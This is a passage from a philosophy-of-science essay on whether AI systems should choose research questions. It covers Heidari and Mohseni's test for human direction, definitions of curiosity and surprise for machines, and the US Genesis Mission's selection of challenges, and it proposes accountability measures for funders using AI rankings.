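These difficulties partly concern the faults of particular systems. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, ask what people should still do if AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. They think an essential aim of science is for people to understand the world, in the service of human ends, and they derive a two-part test for delegating work to AI:

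- **Human understanding:** scientists must still be able to understand, defend and contest the results independently, and must keep the skills to do so.
- **Human direction:** accountable people must judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

A system that chose among ordinary grant proposals could pass the first part and fail the second, because scientists might fully understand every project even though no person had decided that those projects mattered most.

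Heidari and Mohseni divide human authority between two groups. Stakeholders, meaning public institutions and affected communities, should control the goals, priorities and uses of research, while researchers should control hypotheses, methods and interpretation. This is close to Kitcher's 2001 proposal, but Heidari and Mohseni accept that a choice of method can involve a value judgement. They think the two groups should sometimes decide such matters together, which partly answers Longino's objection.

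When a person picks the question an AI ranked first, nobody can observe whether the person really chose it. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want a named researcher to be accountable for each question, give reasons for pursuing it and have real authority to reject the AI's suggestion. A busy researcher or official could still approve whatever the AI ranked first. A funder could check for this by occasionally putting a proposal that reviewers had judged weak at the top of the list. If officials kept approving such proposals, their authority to reject the AI's suggestions would be only nominal.

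They also ask why an AI that understands human values perfectly shouldn't choose the research questions. They answer by comparing the choice to an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the prediction wouldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. In the same way, they argue, a community has to decide for itself what it cares about.

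Heidari and Mohseni cite Kitcher's 2001 book for the view that deliberation among the people affected settles which questions are significant. But the deliberation Kitcher describes is imaginary, and he said institutions may use any means that reach the same agenda. By that standard, a machine that reliably picked that agenda would be as acceptable as a committee that did. Keren's argument that an imagined vote lacks the authority of a real one supports Heidari and Mohseni's conclusion better than Kitcher's book does.

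The comparison with elections also has a weakness, because the public does not usually vote on research questions. Replacing an election with a prediction would take away millions of people's votes, but an AI that selected research questions would mostly replace the judgement of scientists and funders, who choose most questions with little input from the people affected. Heidari and Mohseni concede that current practice falls short of their ideal.

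Suppose the ten richest residents of a town appoint its mayor. A perfect prediction of how the whole town would vote wouldn't have the authority of an election, but most residents could reasonably prefer it to the choice of the ten. The prediction's lack of authority is therefore a good reason to give the public a real say, but it does little to justify leaving the choice to the ten until that happens.

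Heidari and Mohseni reply that poor deliberation should be remedied by including more people. They also welcome AI that collects people's preferences and proposes agendas, as long as people set the standards and make the decision. This is reasonable, but including more people may take years, and funders have to spend their budgets in the meantime. The better reason not to hand over the choice now is that no real system predicts people's values perfectly. The simulated panels in the Korean test got a single yes-or-no decision wrong. Until predictions are much better, a funder could publish them beside its own decisions and explain any large difference. This would put some pressure on the funder without giving the system the final say.

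Full deliberation takes substantial resources, so Heidari and Mohseni would reserve it for major decisions and let people delegate many routine ones. But it is hard to tell which decisions are routine. A system that ranked thousands of cancer proposals and consistently put drugs ahead of prevention would have set a priority that nobody had discussed, even if each choice between two proposals looked technical.

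### Curiosity and surprise as aims for a machine

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, focus more on what would make a machine a good scientist. They want philosophers to help define curiosity, surprise, interest and other scientific aims precisely enough for a computer to pursue them, in terms that apply to machines as well as people. Krenn also helped develop SciMuse.

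Programmers can already give an AI system a simple form of curiosity by rewarding it for actions whose consequences it can't yet predict well. This encourages it to explore. Systems trained this way have learned to play many video games without using the score.

Surprise has two common definitions. *Surprisal* measures how improbable an observation was, while *Bayesian surprise* measures how much it changed one's beliefs:

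surprisal = −log₂ *P*(observation)

Bayesian surprise = Σ *q* log₂(*q* / *p*)

Here *p* is the probability of each hypothesis before the observation and *q* is its probability afterwards. Any exact pattern of static on a television screen is extremely improbable, so its surprisal is very high, but seeing it does not change the probability of any hypothesis, so its Bayesian surprise is zero.

Suppose a trial raises the probability that a drug works from 0.5 to 0.9. The Bayesian surprise is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. That figure is the same whether ten people have the disease or ten million. A machine that selected research questions only by surprise would therefore give no priority to the more common disease.

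Krenn and Champion don't suggest that surprise is enough. They discuss IBM's Chef Watson, which invented recipes by looking for dishes that were both surprising and pleasant, estimating pleasantness from people's ratings of flavours. A comparable program for research would need to estimate how useful a result would be, and people disagree much more about that, since a result that is valuable to a farmer may be worthless to an astronomer. SciMuse's ratings don't solve this problem, because even with more than 4,000 of them, Krenn and Champion say they can't yet explain what makes an idea interesting.

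They expect humans to remain the "strategic leaders" of science, who set its broad directions and divide its resources. They call for transparent ways of making those decisions but don't propose one. Their programme therefore depends on something like the conditioning view. They also share one of Khosrowi's worries about it, warning that hidden biases or badly chosen objectives could leave whole areas unexplored.

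AI systems that look for surprising projects would fit best in the part of a budget that citizens had reserved for open-ended research, where a funder could compare their choices with those of a lottery. But people who value knowledge for its own sake usually want to understand it. Krenn and two colleagues used AI to design more than a dozen gravitational-wave detectors that should in theory be more sensitive than existing plans, and after six months of analysis they still couldn't explain why the designs worked. Heidari and Mohseni would label such results as verified but not yet understood, and pay scientists to explain them.

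### The Genesis Mission

The US government is already trying an arrangement in which officials choose the goals and AI systems help pursue them. The Trump administration's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission*, signed in November 2025, required the energy secretary to list at least 20 national challenges within 60 days. The president's science adviser then had 30 days to review the list and expand it with other agencies.

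In February 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced 26 challenges for the Genesis Mission, including speeding up progress on fusion, predicting water supplies, making buildings cheaper and working on nuclear weapons. It said it had chosen each for its potential to bring measurable benefits to the American people. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP, found that the challenges came largely from existing projects at the department's national laboratories. By October the programme had 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

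This process was well informed, because people at the laboratories know what their fields can do, but it represented the public poorly. The order has no step for asking the public which challenges matter. It provides for outside partners, but they need advanced AI, data, computing power or scientific expertise. At least 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, have signed agreements with the department. Signing doesn't show that they chose the challenges, but it gives them a connection to the programme that a farmer or a patient lacks.

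The challenges also favour Americans. The foreign representatives in the deliberation Kitcher described in 2011 would probably have objected to the work on nuclear weapons. Starting from existing projects was practical, but it tends to preserve earlier priorities, as does a system that learns from past papers.

A list of challenges is not a complete research agenda, because it doesn't show how much funding each challenge should get or which other research should get less. The question of which research should get less has become urgent. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the pledge came as the president's science adviser said total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, has denied reports that his office is diverting research money to it, according to Zhang (2026),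 in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

The order requires a yearly review of the challenges, which is more than many research programmes have. But the same officials carry out the review, and one of its purposes is to keep the list in line with the administration's priorities. Jeannot also warns that the computers and laboratories a government builds will limit what later governments can easily study. People who disagree with the list can't use the order to sue, because it contains the usual clause that it creates no enforceable rights.

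People who object to the Genesis Mission's priorities can appeal to Congress, which controls its funding. IFP reported that the House had signalled it would not fund a proposed $1.2 billion office to support the mission, while the Senate was still deliberating. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that Gil, the Energy Department official, was still asking for more money in November 2026. The mission has public goals and an elected body that can refuse to fund it. Neither constrains an AI company choosing problems for its own unreleased model. IFP wants the department to choose fewer goals and state measurable outcomes for them. That would help voters judge whether the programme was succeeding, but not whether it had chosen the right goals.

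### What a funder would need

A funder can tell an AI system to follow priorities that real people have set through a fair process, but not to pursue the well-ordered agenda, because nobody can specify that agenda. In Larroulet Philippi's terms, the ideal could govern the system as an ideal-procedure but not as an ideal-answer.

A mini-public could set the priorities by dividing the budget among different needs and reserving some of it for open-ended research. Its members would need tutors who disagreed with one another, and would have to hear from people abroad whom the research affects and agree on amounts of money, not just themes. An elected body would then adopt or amend the budget in public. The AI system would rank proposals only within each share of the budget, and the funder would publish the system's target. Khosrowi recommends studying how a system's suggestions change when its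 target changes. If malaria proposals fell sharply when citations replaced treatments as the target, the mini-public should decide which to use.

The funder would need to revise these priorities at fixed times, and sooner after an epidemic or a major discovery. Applicants would learn to write for the system's target, so the funder would need to change the target regularly too. The funder should also look for good research that the system was passing over. A funder that made 200 grants a year could award 20 by lot among all proposals that reviewers considered sound, whatever their rank. Twenty grants would provide little evidence in one year, but a decade would produce 200 projects to compare with the system's choices.

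Finally, people would need a way to challenge the system. A scientist should be able to show that it had misread her proposal, and a group of farmers should be able to object that it judged crop research only by yield. Explaining the ranking to the farmers wouldn't be enough, because they object to the target it was based on. They would need to see the target and the data behind it, and to be heard by a body that was independent of the funder and the developer and could order a new ranking. Appeals would delay some grants, but the funder could limit the delay by paying for undisputed projects during the appeals.
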